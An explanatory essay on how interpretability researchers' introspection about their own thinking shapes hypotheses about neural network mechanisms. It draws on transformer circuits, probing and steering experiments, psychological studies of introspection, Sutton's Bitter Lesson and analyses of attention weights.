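# How researchers' introspection about their own thinking shapes interpretability hypotheses

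## What interpretability researchers look for inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network arrives at its output. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, the parameters, that no engineer chooses. A language model starts with random parameters. During training it predicts the next word in snippets of text, trillions of times, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the process to growing tomatoes, because a gardener can water and weed without being able to say how the plant works. Developers can read every parameter of the finished model and record its internal activity (the activations) on any prompt, but they lack an account of the procedure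 these numbers carry out. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the name mechanistic interpretability for work that looks for that procedure in the parameters and activations.

Nobody can search billions of numbers without some idea of what might be in them. Many of the ideas come from introspection, a person's observation or report of how their own thinking works. People plan ahead, hold concepts in mind and pay attention, so researchers have looked for plans, concepts and attention in networks. (A language model can also write out an account of how it reached an answer. That is a model self-report, a different kind of evidence from a person's introspection.)

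### One prompt on its way through a model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person explaining the same answer would probably say that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Whether the model takes the same steps is an empirical question, and investigating it requires some understanding of the parts of the network.

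Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers that training has fixed for that token. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each position in the text then keeps its own vector all the way through, and every layer of the network adds something to it. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 such layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

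$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where Attn and MLP are the two parts of a layer. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have contributed so far. That lets researchers ask which part contributed what. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

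At first, the vector at the last word, "is", contains no information about Dallas. A transformer without any layers could only predict the next token from the current one, which is enough to guess "Obama" after "Barack" but not enough here. Attention heads solve this by moving information between positions. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. At every position, a head compares a vector computed there (the query) with vectors computed at that position and earlier ones (the keys). It turns these comparisons into weights that add up to one, then uses the weights to add a mixture of information from those positions to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head takes information from and what information it takes are separable calculations.

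The other part of the layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, typically four times the number of dimensions in the stream. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron and adds the result back to the stream. Barez and colleagues describe a rough split in which heads route information, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve facts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Austin" gets the highest probability.

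### Features and circuits

Engineers know all of this exactly because they built it, but none of it refers to Texas. Saying that the model "used Texas" is a claim about what its activity represents. Some neurons respond to only one thing, so a researcher might first look for a neuron that responds only to Texas, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no obvious feature in common. This may be partly because networks represent more things than they have neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several.

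Interpretability researchers look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that a network represents in its internal activity, often as directions, meaning weighted combinations of many neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes neurons and heads as coordinates of the architecture, and features as hypotheses about the variables the model uses. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity predict the presence of a concept and causally affect behaviour connected with that concept. They add that the concept need not have a human name, although most research has stayed with concepts that do. Elsewhere in the survey, however, they reserve "feature" for representations of concepts that people can interpret. This inconsistency matters when asking how far human ideas shape the field, because the narrower usage leaves no word for a representation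 that no person would recognise.

A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out a task. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found features for Dallas that promote features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" that promote features for naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features then jointly promote "Austin", which matches the two-step route a person would report. The researchers also found a shortcut that runs alongside this route.

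### Where the guess enters each method

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the field's methods into two kinds. In one, a researcher proposes a concept and looks for the part of the network that corresponds to it. In the other, the researcher takes the network apart and then asks what each part does. Both rely on human ideas, the first from the start and the second when the researcher labels the parts.

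A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. To test whether a model represents which state a city is in, a researcher could collect prompts about many American cities, label each with its state, and train a probe to predict the label from the activations at the city's name. Researchers need a hypothesis about what the network represents before they can label the prompts. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes can therefore find only concepts that someone was already looking for. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

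Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher replaces some activations in one run with those from another and observes how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running "the capital of France is" with some activations taken from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched activations carry information that distinguishes the two answers. The method can't detect what the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city, so the choice of prompts reflects the researcher's hypothesis about which differences matter.

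Ablation means removing a component, often by setting its activity to zero, to see what depends on it. Researchers can ablate every attention head in turn without a theory of what heads do, but they must first choose which task to score. On the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues used a related but stronger intervention, pushing groups of features to negative values. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Results are not always this clear, and Quanta Magazine describes networks in which other components compensated for one that researchers had switched off.

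In steering, the researcher adds a chosen direction to the activations to change behaviour. The change in output tests a hypothesis about what the direction represents. Lindsey and colleagues combined suppression with steering by turning down the Texas features and turning up California features that they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step, because there would be no reason for California's capital to appear if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Some replacements that were not American states needed stronger steering before the answer changed.

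A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, without being told which features to find. Its design assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once, but those are guesses about networks and owe little to introspection. Human expectations matter again when someone interprets a feature, usually by reading the passages on which it is most active. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment with the language model BERT in which annotators assigned strikingly different meanings to the same directions, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

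An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues used one to find the Dallas circuit. They built a replacement model that substitutes 30 million learned features for the MLP neurons, traced the influences between those features, and discarded the weak ones. They then grouped related features by hand and named the groups before running the suppression experiments. Because the replacement model copies the original's attention patterns, a graph can show that information moved from one word to another but not why an attention head moved it. They treat each graph as a hypothesis about the real model, and report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

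Much circuit research also involves intuitive guesses that are seldom published. Sharkey and colleagues describe researchers guessing a component's role, designing an experiment, revising the guess and repeating the process, then presenting only the final description in their paper. Readers then have little chance of telling where the successful idea came from or how many others failed.

### Reports, brains and networks

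When a researcher finds a network's mechanism familiar or strange, they may be comparing it with what human brains do or with what people report about their thinking. Researchers forming a hypothesis have these reports but hardly ever the facts about the brain, so saying that a model "does it the way we do" usually means that it does it the way we say we do. Sharkey and colleagues find it tempting to suppose that language models produce their humanlike text by humanlike processes, but they observe in a footnote that science has no mechanistic account of how people produce text either.

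Vision offers the clearest case of researchers finding features in a network that introspection had not suggested to them. Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves, which anybody might have guessed, and which neuroscientists had already found in the visual cortex of animals. They also found neurons that respond when one side of a small patch of the image is full of fine detail and the other side is smooth, as when a sharp object stands against a blurred background. Later layers use these high-low frequency detectors to find the boundaries of objects. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports fifteen of them in a single layer of InceptionV1 and shows similar ones in three other networks. The researchers had not expected these detectors, despite their own lifelong experience of distinguishing objects from backgrounds.

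Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found something similar in mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded neurons in the first cortical stage of vision and trained a network to predict their responses. They then used the network to generate images that it predicted would strongly excite a given neuron, and showed them to the same mice. Many of the neurons responded to a patch of the visual field with two parts, one where they respond to a texture even when it shifts, and one where they respond to a fixed pattern. In about 77 per cent of a random sample of 1,200 neurons, the texture part preferred finer detail than the fixed part did. Testing the images on the mice matters because a resemblance between brain and network would mean little if it came only from the network that generated the images. In the study's preprint, *Bipartite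 invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025) note that similar patterns strongly activate some units in artificial networks.

The parallel is loose, and it concerns mice, which can't report how they see. But it illustrates that a mechanism can resemble what a brain does even when it is missing from people's accounts of how they see. So an "alien" mechanism here is one that matches no procedure people report using, whether or not brains do something similar. The Dallas circuit, by contrast, matches what a person would report, but the experiments provide no evidence about what happens in that person's head.

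### Two sources of guesses

Introspection leads to human-like hypotheses, which are guesses that a network solves a task using the steps or concepts that people report using themselves. Researchers also draw on architectural intuition, which is a guess based on how the network is built or trained. For the Dallas prompt, introspection suggests that the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas. Training suggests a simpler route, since a model that has read so much text may have memorised the ending from a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues raised both possibilities, and each turned out to be partly right.

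Introspection and a model's architecture can also suggest opposite hypotheses. The architectural view suggests that a model that learned to predict one word at a time would write a line of verse without choosing the rhyme until it reached the end. People who write couplets are more likely to report choosing the rhyme word early, and the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku favours that guess, at least for some poems. Introspection is a worse guide in other cases. People report carrying digits when they add, but a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Sharkey and colleagues recount that image networks rely more than people do on texture, such as that of an elephant's hide, and have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

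Language models can plan a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it, as people often do, and researchers who distrusted introspection altogether would have bet against finding this. But researchers who trusted introspection would have expected a model to add by carrying digits, and would have searched for a method it didn't use. This raises the question of when researchers can rely on guesses based on their own thinking.

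## What people can know of their own thinking, and how it entered AI research

Psychologists have tested introspection by influencing people in measurable ways and then asking what influenced them. People often answer wrongly, though they do better on some questions than others. This matters for interpretability because a researcher who expects a network to plan a line of verse or carry digits is relying on a similar report about their own mind.

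### Explaining a choice afterwards

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case against introspection. In one study, they posed as consumer researchers in a shop, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

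In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the average share of students who gave the word the pairs were meant to prompt (here, "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

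An older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson review is closer to what happens when a researcher has an idea. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the hint. Some people had first watched Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which he had established did not help. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the moving cord had played any part. One participant, a psychology professor, reported that the idea had arrived complete, along with images of monkeys swinging from trees.

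Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who are asked what caused a judgement seldom consult a memory of making it. Instead, they infer a plausible cause from theories they share with the people around them. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with an application file for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during the interview. Women who read the file rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how each fact had affected their ratings. A separate group of observers never saw the file and estimated how facts like these would affect a person's judgement.

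| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' estimates | Correlation of readers' reports with the actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose estimates correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of introspective access only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess from a general description of the situation.

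That standard is useful for interpretability too. Suppose a researcher expects a model to use Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin because they would answer the question that way themselves. Somebody who had only read a description of the question would propose the same step. The guess may be good, but it is good because the researcher knows how the problem breaks into parts, and introspection may have contributed nothing.

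Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their evidence. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong (although their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports). Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and the factor under study may have mattered less than another that people reported correctly. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review of earlier research selective and argued that participants' sense of what the experimenter expected could explain the new data. A 1978 reanalysis of the job-applicant study found problems with the original statistics and evidence that the readers did have access to their own thinking.

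*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study asks about the wrong thing. It argues that introspection is about the process of deciding and was never supposed to reveal the causes of that process, such as the position of the stockings. The distinction is fair, and it leaves open the possibility that people can describe the steps they go through. But interpretability researchers usually want to know the causes as well, because a proposed circuit is a claim about what produced the output.

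Nisbett and Wilson mostly inferred errors by comparing groups, so they could rarely show that a particular person was mistaken. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) were able to do so in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. The figure was still no more than 26 per cent when it included everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something. Participants were not significantly more likely to notice the swap when the two faces were very different.

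Some participants explained their choice by a feature that only the substituted face had, which can't have been the reason. Others mentioned a feature of the face they had originally picked, so the real choice had left some trace. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real choices and explanations of choices participants had never made. A vivid, confident explanation is therefore poor evidence of its own truth. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, point out that no programme of experiments was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, and present this "choice blindness" as a way to do so. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) found the same effect when they swapped jams and teas. People detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than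 half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

### Strategies in mental arithmetic

Reports about arithmetic can be checked in a way that reports about choosing a face can't, because arithmetic has correct procedures and the time a person takes to answer limits which one they could have used. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes an experiment Siegler ran with Elsbeth Stern on German second-graders, using problems of the form A + B − B. A child can solve 18 + 5 − 5 by adding and subtracting, or notice that the fives cancel and say 18 at once. The 31 children who didn't use this shortcut in the first session went on to solve problems once a week, eight sessions in all, and explained after each answer how they had reached it.

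In *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*, Siegler and Stern (1998) looked for cases where children said they had added and subtracted all the numbers but had answered within four seconds, with no sign of counting. They reasoned that this was too fast for the calculation the children described. Almost 90 per cent of the children used the shortcut in this way before they first reported using it. Solution times fell abruptly, from an average of 12 seconds on the three preceding problems to less than 3 seconds on the first unreported use of the shortcut. Among children who received only problems that the shortcut solves, 80 per cent reported it within five problems of first using it.

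A child might notice the shortcut and still tell an adult that they had calculated, because schools ask for calculation. The timings can't rule that out. But they do show that, for a while, the children wrongly described how they had solved a problem with only a few steps, seconds after finishing it.

Siegler and Roberto Araya later simulated these children on a computer, which changed Siegler's view of the original data. He and Stern had counted five strategies from what the children did and said. The simulation reproduced all five patterns with only two strategies, ordinary calculation and the shortcut, because the shortcut could interrupt a calculation at different points. In the simulation, a strategy became reportable only after enough use, and slow strategies reached that threshold sooner than quick ones. Other mechanisms might produce the same behaviour, but if this one is right, the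 number of procedures people describe can differ from the number they have.

Adults' reports of how they do arithmetic also depend on how the experimenter asks. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001), in *Telling stories*, varied the instructions given to adults solving simple problems, and the adults' reported strategies shifted towards those the instructions emphasised. Remembering an answer and calculating it can each take about a second, so someone unsure which they did may well report whichever the instructions made sound normal. Language models also give schoolbook accounts of arithmetic. When asked how it added two numbers, Claude 3.5 Haiku describes carrying the one, although its internal activity shows a different method.

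### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly studied the wrong kind of report. Their argument depends on a model of memory in which whatever people attend to while working on a problem sits in short-term memory, and they can put it into words with little extra effort. People who are thinking in words only have to speak, while people who are thinking in images have to translate, which takes longer but needn't change the thinking. But asking people to report only certain thoughts, or to give reasons for what they are doing, makes them look for information they wouldn't otherwise have attended to. If that information was never in memory, they have to infer it.

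On this account, most of the failures that Nisbett and Wilson collected are to be expected. The questions often gave participants enough background to answer without remembering anything. Some required information that no participant could have had, such as why they had behaved differently from people in another experimental group, or how they would have reacted to a passage they hadn't read. Often, too much time had passed for the relevant thoughts to remain in short-term memory.

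Ericsson and Simon use subgoals to show what a good report looks like. If people are asked whether they used subgoals to solve a problem, a yes proves little, because they could say it without remembering anything they did. If they describe a particular subgoal that is relevant to the problem and fits their moves, the answer is much harder to explain unless the subgoal was in their memory. Even then, Ericsson and Simon treat the report as data that a theory must explain, and don't assume that it describes the underlying process correctly.

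They also cite card-sorting experiments in which people stated a rule as they worked. An early study had found that people sorted correctly more often than they could state a correct rule, as though something other than the rule were guiding them. Dulany and O'Connell showed in 1963 that lucky guesses accounted for the gap. In their own data, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But predicting where you are about to put a card is fairly easy, and doing it accurately doesn't show how the rule came to mind.

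Thinking aloud leaves out some mental processes that matter a great deal for interpretability. Ericsson and Simon accept that recognising something leaves no intermediate steps in short-term memory, and that practised skills lose the steps they once had. Nisbett and Wilson borrow an example from the psychologist George Miller, in which people asked for their mother's maiden name produce it immediately but have no idea how. Fluent speakers have much the same trouble explaining how they choose the next word, as does anyone explaining how they see where an object ends and its background begins. Introspection is least helpful for tasks like these, which language and vision networks perform constantly.

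People's reports of their thinking are most reliable when they describe particular thoughts, during the task or immediately afterwards, and the steps are slow enough to notice. Later comparisons support the emphasis on timing. In one set of experiments, reports collected after the task showed substantial forgetting or fabrication on every task, and the researchers concluded that psychologists should check each kind of report rather than rely on a theory of when people are accurate. Explanations of causes are much less reliable, as are general accounts of how one usually does something. "I thought of Texas" is therefore a better starting point for a hypothesis than "I answered Austin because I reasoned geographically". Thinking of a rhyme word before writing the line is also the kind of event a poet could report well. But interpretability researchers seldom record anyone thinking aloud. They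 are more likely to imagine how they would do the task, which produces a general account that an observer could supply just as easily.

### From protocols to programs

Herbert Simon had a long-standing interest in defending people's reports of their own thinking, because he and Allen Newell had already used such reports to build AI. In 1957 they began work on the General Problem Solver with the programmer J. C. Shaw. Newell and Simon recorded students thinking aloud as they transformed one logical formula into another, looked for the students' method in the transcripts (the "protocols"), and wrote a program that used it. They then compared the program's record of its steps with what a student had said.

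The program uses means-ends analysis. It compares its current state with the goal, finds a difference between them, and looks up an operation that reduces that kind of difference. If it can't apply the operation yet, it sets a subgoal of reaching a state where it can. Newell and Simon's example was a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance. If the car won't start because it needs a new battery, getting one becomes the subgoal, and so on.

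Newell and Simon were careful by the standards of research on introspection. They used reports people gave during the task and turned their theory into a program that had to produce the behaviour itself. A match between the program and a student is still weak evidence that both work in the same way, since the student's report leaves out anything the student did without noticing. The program could solve logic exercises and puzzles, but people had to describe each problem to it as states, differences and operations. It never became general in practice.

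Builders of knowledge-based systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, also had people think aloud. *Think aloud method*, a manual for collecting protocols by van Someren, Barnard and Barnard, covers both building such systems and theories of problem solving. An engineer who interviews a specialist faces the problem Ericsson and Simon described, because practice has removed many of the steps from the specialist's memory. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that even clinicians and stockbrokers who correctly describe how they weigh evidence are often reciting rules they learned in training.

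### Whether Sutton's objection carries over to explanation

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, attacked this tradition in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a task into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then stalls. Meanwhile, general methods that use more computation, chiefly search and learning, overtake the hand-built systems. In chess, a system using massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton describes similar histories in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that building in "how we think we think" doesn't work in the long run. His wording implies that this is partly because people's beliefs about their thinking may be wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson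 had argued.

Sutton is writing about how to build systems, however, and a mistaken guess does less damage when the aim is to explain a system. A rule written into a chess program restricts how the program plays, whereas a researcher can test a false hypothesis about a trained network and drop it without having changed the network. Sutton's historical examples are therefore no reason to avoid introspection as a source of hypotheses.

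Sutton's essay does apply in another way. He holds that the contents of minds are too complex for simple accounts, and that researchers should build systems that can make discoveries instead of systems that contain what people have already discovered. A system that makes its own discoveries need not make the ones people would have written down. Training rewards a network for correct predictions, whatever procedure leads to them, and the small transformer that learned modular addition did it through Fourier transforms, a procedure nobody reports using. Networks may still learn human-like steps. Finding the state before the capital is an efficient way to answer many questions about many cities, so training may well produce that step for reasons unrelated to how people think.

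Sutton's complaint has its closest parallel in the labour that interpretability requires. If a person has to guess each mechanism before anyone can test it, interpretability advances only as fast as people can guess, while networks grow with the supply of computation. That is a good reason to prefer methods that learn their own description of a network's activity. But unlike a chess program's moves, an explanation has to make sense to people, so it has to use human concepts somewhere. It seems researchers should therefore be ready to revise these concepts. Leavitt and Morcos made a related complaint in 2020 that the field relied on intuition without stating hypotheses that an experiment could refute.

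### What researchers write about their hunches

In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda warns readers who are breaking a network's activity into features against "projecting what we want to be true". Nanda's own argument for treating features as directions relies mainly on intuition about the architecture. A transformer mostly adds vectors and multiplies them by matrices, so a later layer can easily read off how far a vector points in a given direction, and directions would therefore be a convenient way to store information. Nanda stresses that the question is what would be useful to the model, rather than what the researcher would like to find.

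The same glossary defines the field's goal in a way that can bring human expectations back in. Nanda describes the field as reverse engineering networks down to "human-interpretable algorithms", so a researcher can carefully avoid projecting them onto a network and still look only for answers that a person could recognise.

A guide for newcomers, last updated in September 2025, divides research into finding an idea, exploring until one has some hunches, testing hypotheses, and writing up. It tells readers to treat every result as false until proven otherwise, and to be most suspicious of the exciting ones. It also recommends reading a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out before answering, to guess its algorithm. This is roughly the model's equivalent of thinking aloud. But Ericsson and Simon trusted people who think aloud because of a theory of human short-term memory, and nobody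 has shown that the theory fits a transformer.

Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, approach the written record from the other end, by counting. They use a measure called AnthroScore, which hides the name of a system in a sentence and asks another language model, RoBERTa, which pronoun would fit the gap. For a system $x$ in a sentence $s$, the score is

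$$A(s_x) = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she})}{P(\text{it})}$$

A score above zero means RoBERTa assigns a higher probability to "he" or "she" than to "it". The verb in "the network understood the question", for example, might raise the score. Ibrahim and Cheng count an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scores above zero.

They applied this to 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024 that mention a system, network or model. The anthropomorphic share rose from 34 per cent in January 2023 to 40 per cent in December 2024. Among papers on large language models, it rose from just over 40 per cent to 48 per cent. In an older collection of 41,836 abstracts on language processing, it rose from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022. The three topics with the highest rates in that collection were ethics, dialogue systems, and interpretability and model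 analysis. Research on syntax and semantics had some of the lowest rates.

These numbers are a loose measure of wording. Somebody who writes that a model "knows" a fact may mean only that a probe can recover it. Some of the verbs that appear most in high-scoring sentences are common in writing about language models, so part of the rise may reflect a change in topic. A long abstract is also more likely than a short one to include a high-scoring sentence. The figure for interpretability comes from a collection that covers every kind of model analysis and ends in 2022, before most of the work on circuits in large language models.

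Ibrahim and Cheng argue more broadly that such wording reflects assumptions that steer research. Chain-of-thought prompting, for instance, fits the idea that reasoning happens in words, and they contrast it with a method that feeds a model's internal vectors back into it without turning them into text. They credit human comparisons with real advances and want researchers only to stop relying on them by default. Oddly, given the counts, they list using mechanistic interpretability to steer models as one of the alternatives to human-like thinking. This could still be consistent with the counts, since researchers may describe a network in human terms while using methods that don't depend on the description.

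Evidence of this sort can establish what researchers say motivated them, what they advise others to do, and how their language has changed, but not what produced a particular hypothesis. A researcher who writes that an idea came from reflecting on their own thinking is explaining a cause after the event, the kind of report that was least accurate in Nisbett and Wilson's studies. Like the people in Maier's laboratory, they may sincerely misremember where the idea came from, which could have been a colleague's remark. A researcher who credits the mathematics may equally have begun with a hunch about people. Papers that present only the finished account make the origin of an idea harder to check. Dated notes that researchers wrote before each experiment would be better evidence, for much the same reason that thinking aloud is better than explaining afterwards.

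Researchers' introspection could plausibly have some influence on their hypotheses even when no one mentions it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people use their own mental life as a reference point when something unfamiliar is complex or ambiguous, because it is the most readily available example. A language model's internal activity is both complex and ambiguous. But the paper's account is about people in general, and it does not measure how interpretability researchers arrive at hypotheses.

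### People who describe themselves as language models

Ideas about machines can also shape how people understand their own thinking. Freire and colleagues use the term mechanomorphism for attributing machine-like properties to things that aren't machines, and argue that people who find human traits in machines may come to find machine traits in people. Capraro (2026) coins the term *LLMorphism* for the newest version, the belief that human thought works like a large language model. People may conclude from a model's humanlike language that their own minds work the same way, and phrases like "next-token prediction" and "pattern completion" give them words to describe their thinking in those terms. Capraro considers the inference a mistake, because similar language can come from different processes, and acknowledges that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is.

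If people explain their thinking with theories their culture supplies, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed, then a culture full of language models will supply new theories, and interpretability researchers are more exposed to them than most people. A match between a researcher's introspection and a network's mechanism would then be weaker evidence of a real similarity, because exposure to language models would have shaped the researcher's description. Think-aloud protocols from before language models existed would make a safer comparison, although psychologists recorded many of them when they were already describing thought as a computer program.

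## Reading attention patterns

Attention is the clearest case of a network component named with a word from introspection. *Cognitive Functions of the Brain* (2019) repeats William James's nineteenth-century definition, in which the mind takes hold of one of several possible objects or trains of thought in "clear and vivid form". Most people would recognise this experience, and would probably agree that they tend not to notice what they aren't attending to. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives the example of people who counted basketball passes in a video and missed someone in a gorilla suit, though it adds that other researchers have disputed part of this work.

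Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio brought the word "attention" into machine translation with *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014). Earlier translation networks had to encode a whole source sentence in one fixed-length vector. Theirs kept a vector for every source word and computed a new weighted mixture of them for each word of the translation. The title uses the plainer word "align" for this operation, but in the text they wrote that "intuitively" it was a mechanism of attention, and that the half of the network that produces the translation "decides" which parts of the sentence to attend to.

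### The formula and a small example

Transformers use the version from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017):

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of the positions in the text. A value is the information that a head can copy from a position. Multiplying $Q$ by $K^{\top}$ gives every query a score against every key, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, stops the scores from growing with that number. The softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides the results by their total for each query, so a head's weights for each query add up to one.

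This example uses invented numbers for one attention head at the last word of "Then Mary laughed". The dimension $d_k$ is 4, and the query at "laughed" is (1, 1, 1, 1).

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Then | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.07, 0.07) |
| Mary | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (4, 0) | (0.98, 0) |
| laughed | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.09) |

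The head's output is the sum of the last column, (1.05, 0.16). "Then" contributes about a tenth as much as "Mary" because its value vector is so short, even though it has two-thirds of the weight and would dominate a picture of the weights.

Whether "Then" mattered depends on how a researcher removes it. Setting its value to zero barely changes the output, which becomes (0.98, 0.09). Hiding the token from the head makes the softmax redistribute its weight to the other two tokens, which raises the weight on "Mary" to 0.731 and nearly triples the output to (2.92, 0.27). So a token can contribute almost nothing directly and still have a large effect by taking up weight that would otherwise go to other tokens.

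A high weight can be misleading for other reasons. After the first layer, the vector at "Mary" also contains information that earlier heads copied there, so a high weight on that position doesn't show that the head is using information about the word itself. Another head may also cancel the head's output, or later layers may not use it.

Researchers say that a head "attends to" a token when it gives the token a high weight, and the phrase needn't mean more than that. People attend to roughly one thing at a time, but GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers often study, has 144 heads that each compute their own weights at every position. Information that one head gives little weight isn't lost either, because it stays in the residual stream for the others. Some heads do jobs that wouldn't normally be called paying attention, such as comparing the position in a line of text with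 the line's width.

### Attention weights as explanations

For several years, researchers in language processing coloured the words of an input by their attention weights and presented the picture as an explanation of the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the coloured words were responsible for the model's output. They mainly used recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with a single layer of attention on top.

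One of Jain and Wallace's networks classed a film review as negative and put a lot of attention weight on "waste". They kept everything else fixed and looked for the most different set of attention weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. They found one with most of its weight on "was", and the network's score was 0.01 in both cases. Shuffling the original weights at random typically moved the score by only 0.006. For most of their datasets, they could find very different weights that changed the output by about a percentage point at most. One exception was a network that detected diabetes from patients' hospital notes. Changing its attention weights did change the answer, presumably because a few words in the notes give the diagnosis away.

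They also compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how much the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and the effect of deleting the word. On a scale where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, the weights' average agreement with the gradient ranged from −0.02 to 0.49. In a simpler network, where the vector at each position depended only on the word there, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.79. This difference suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the original network mixes information from different words before the attention layer.

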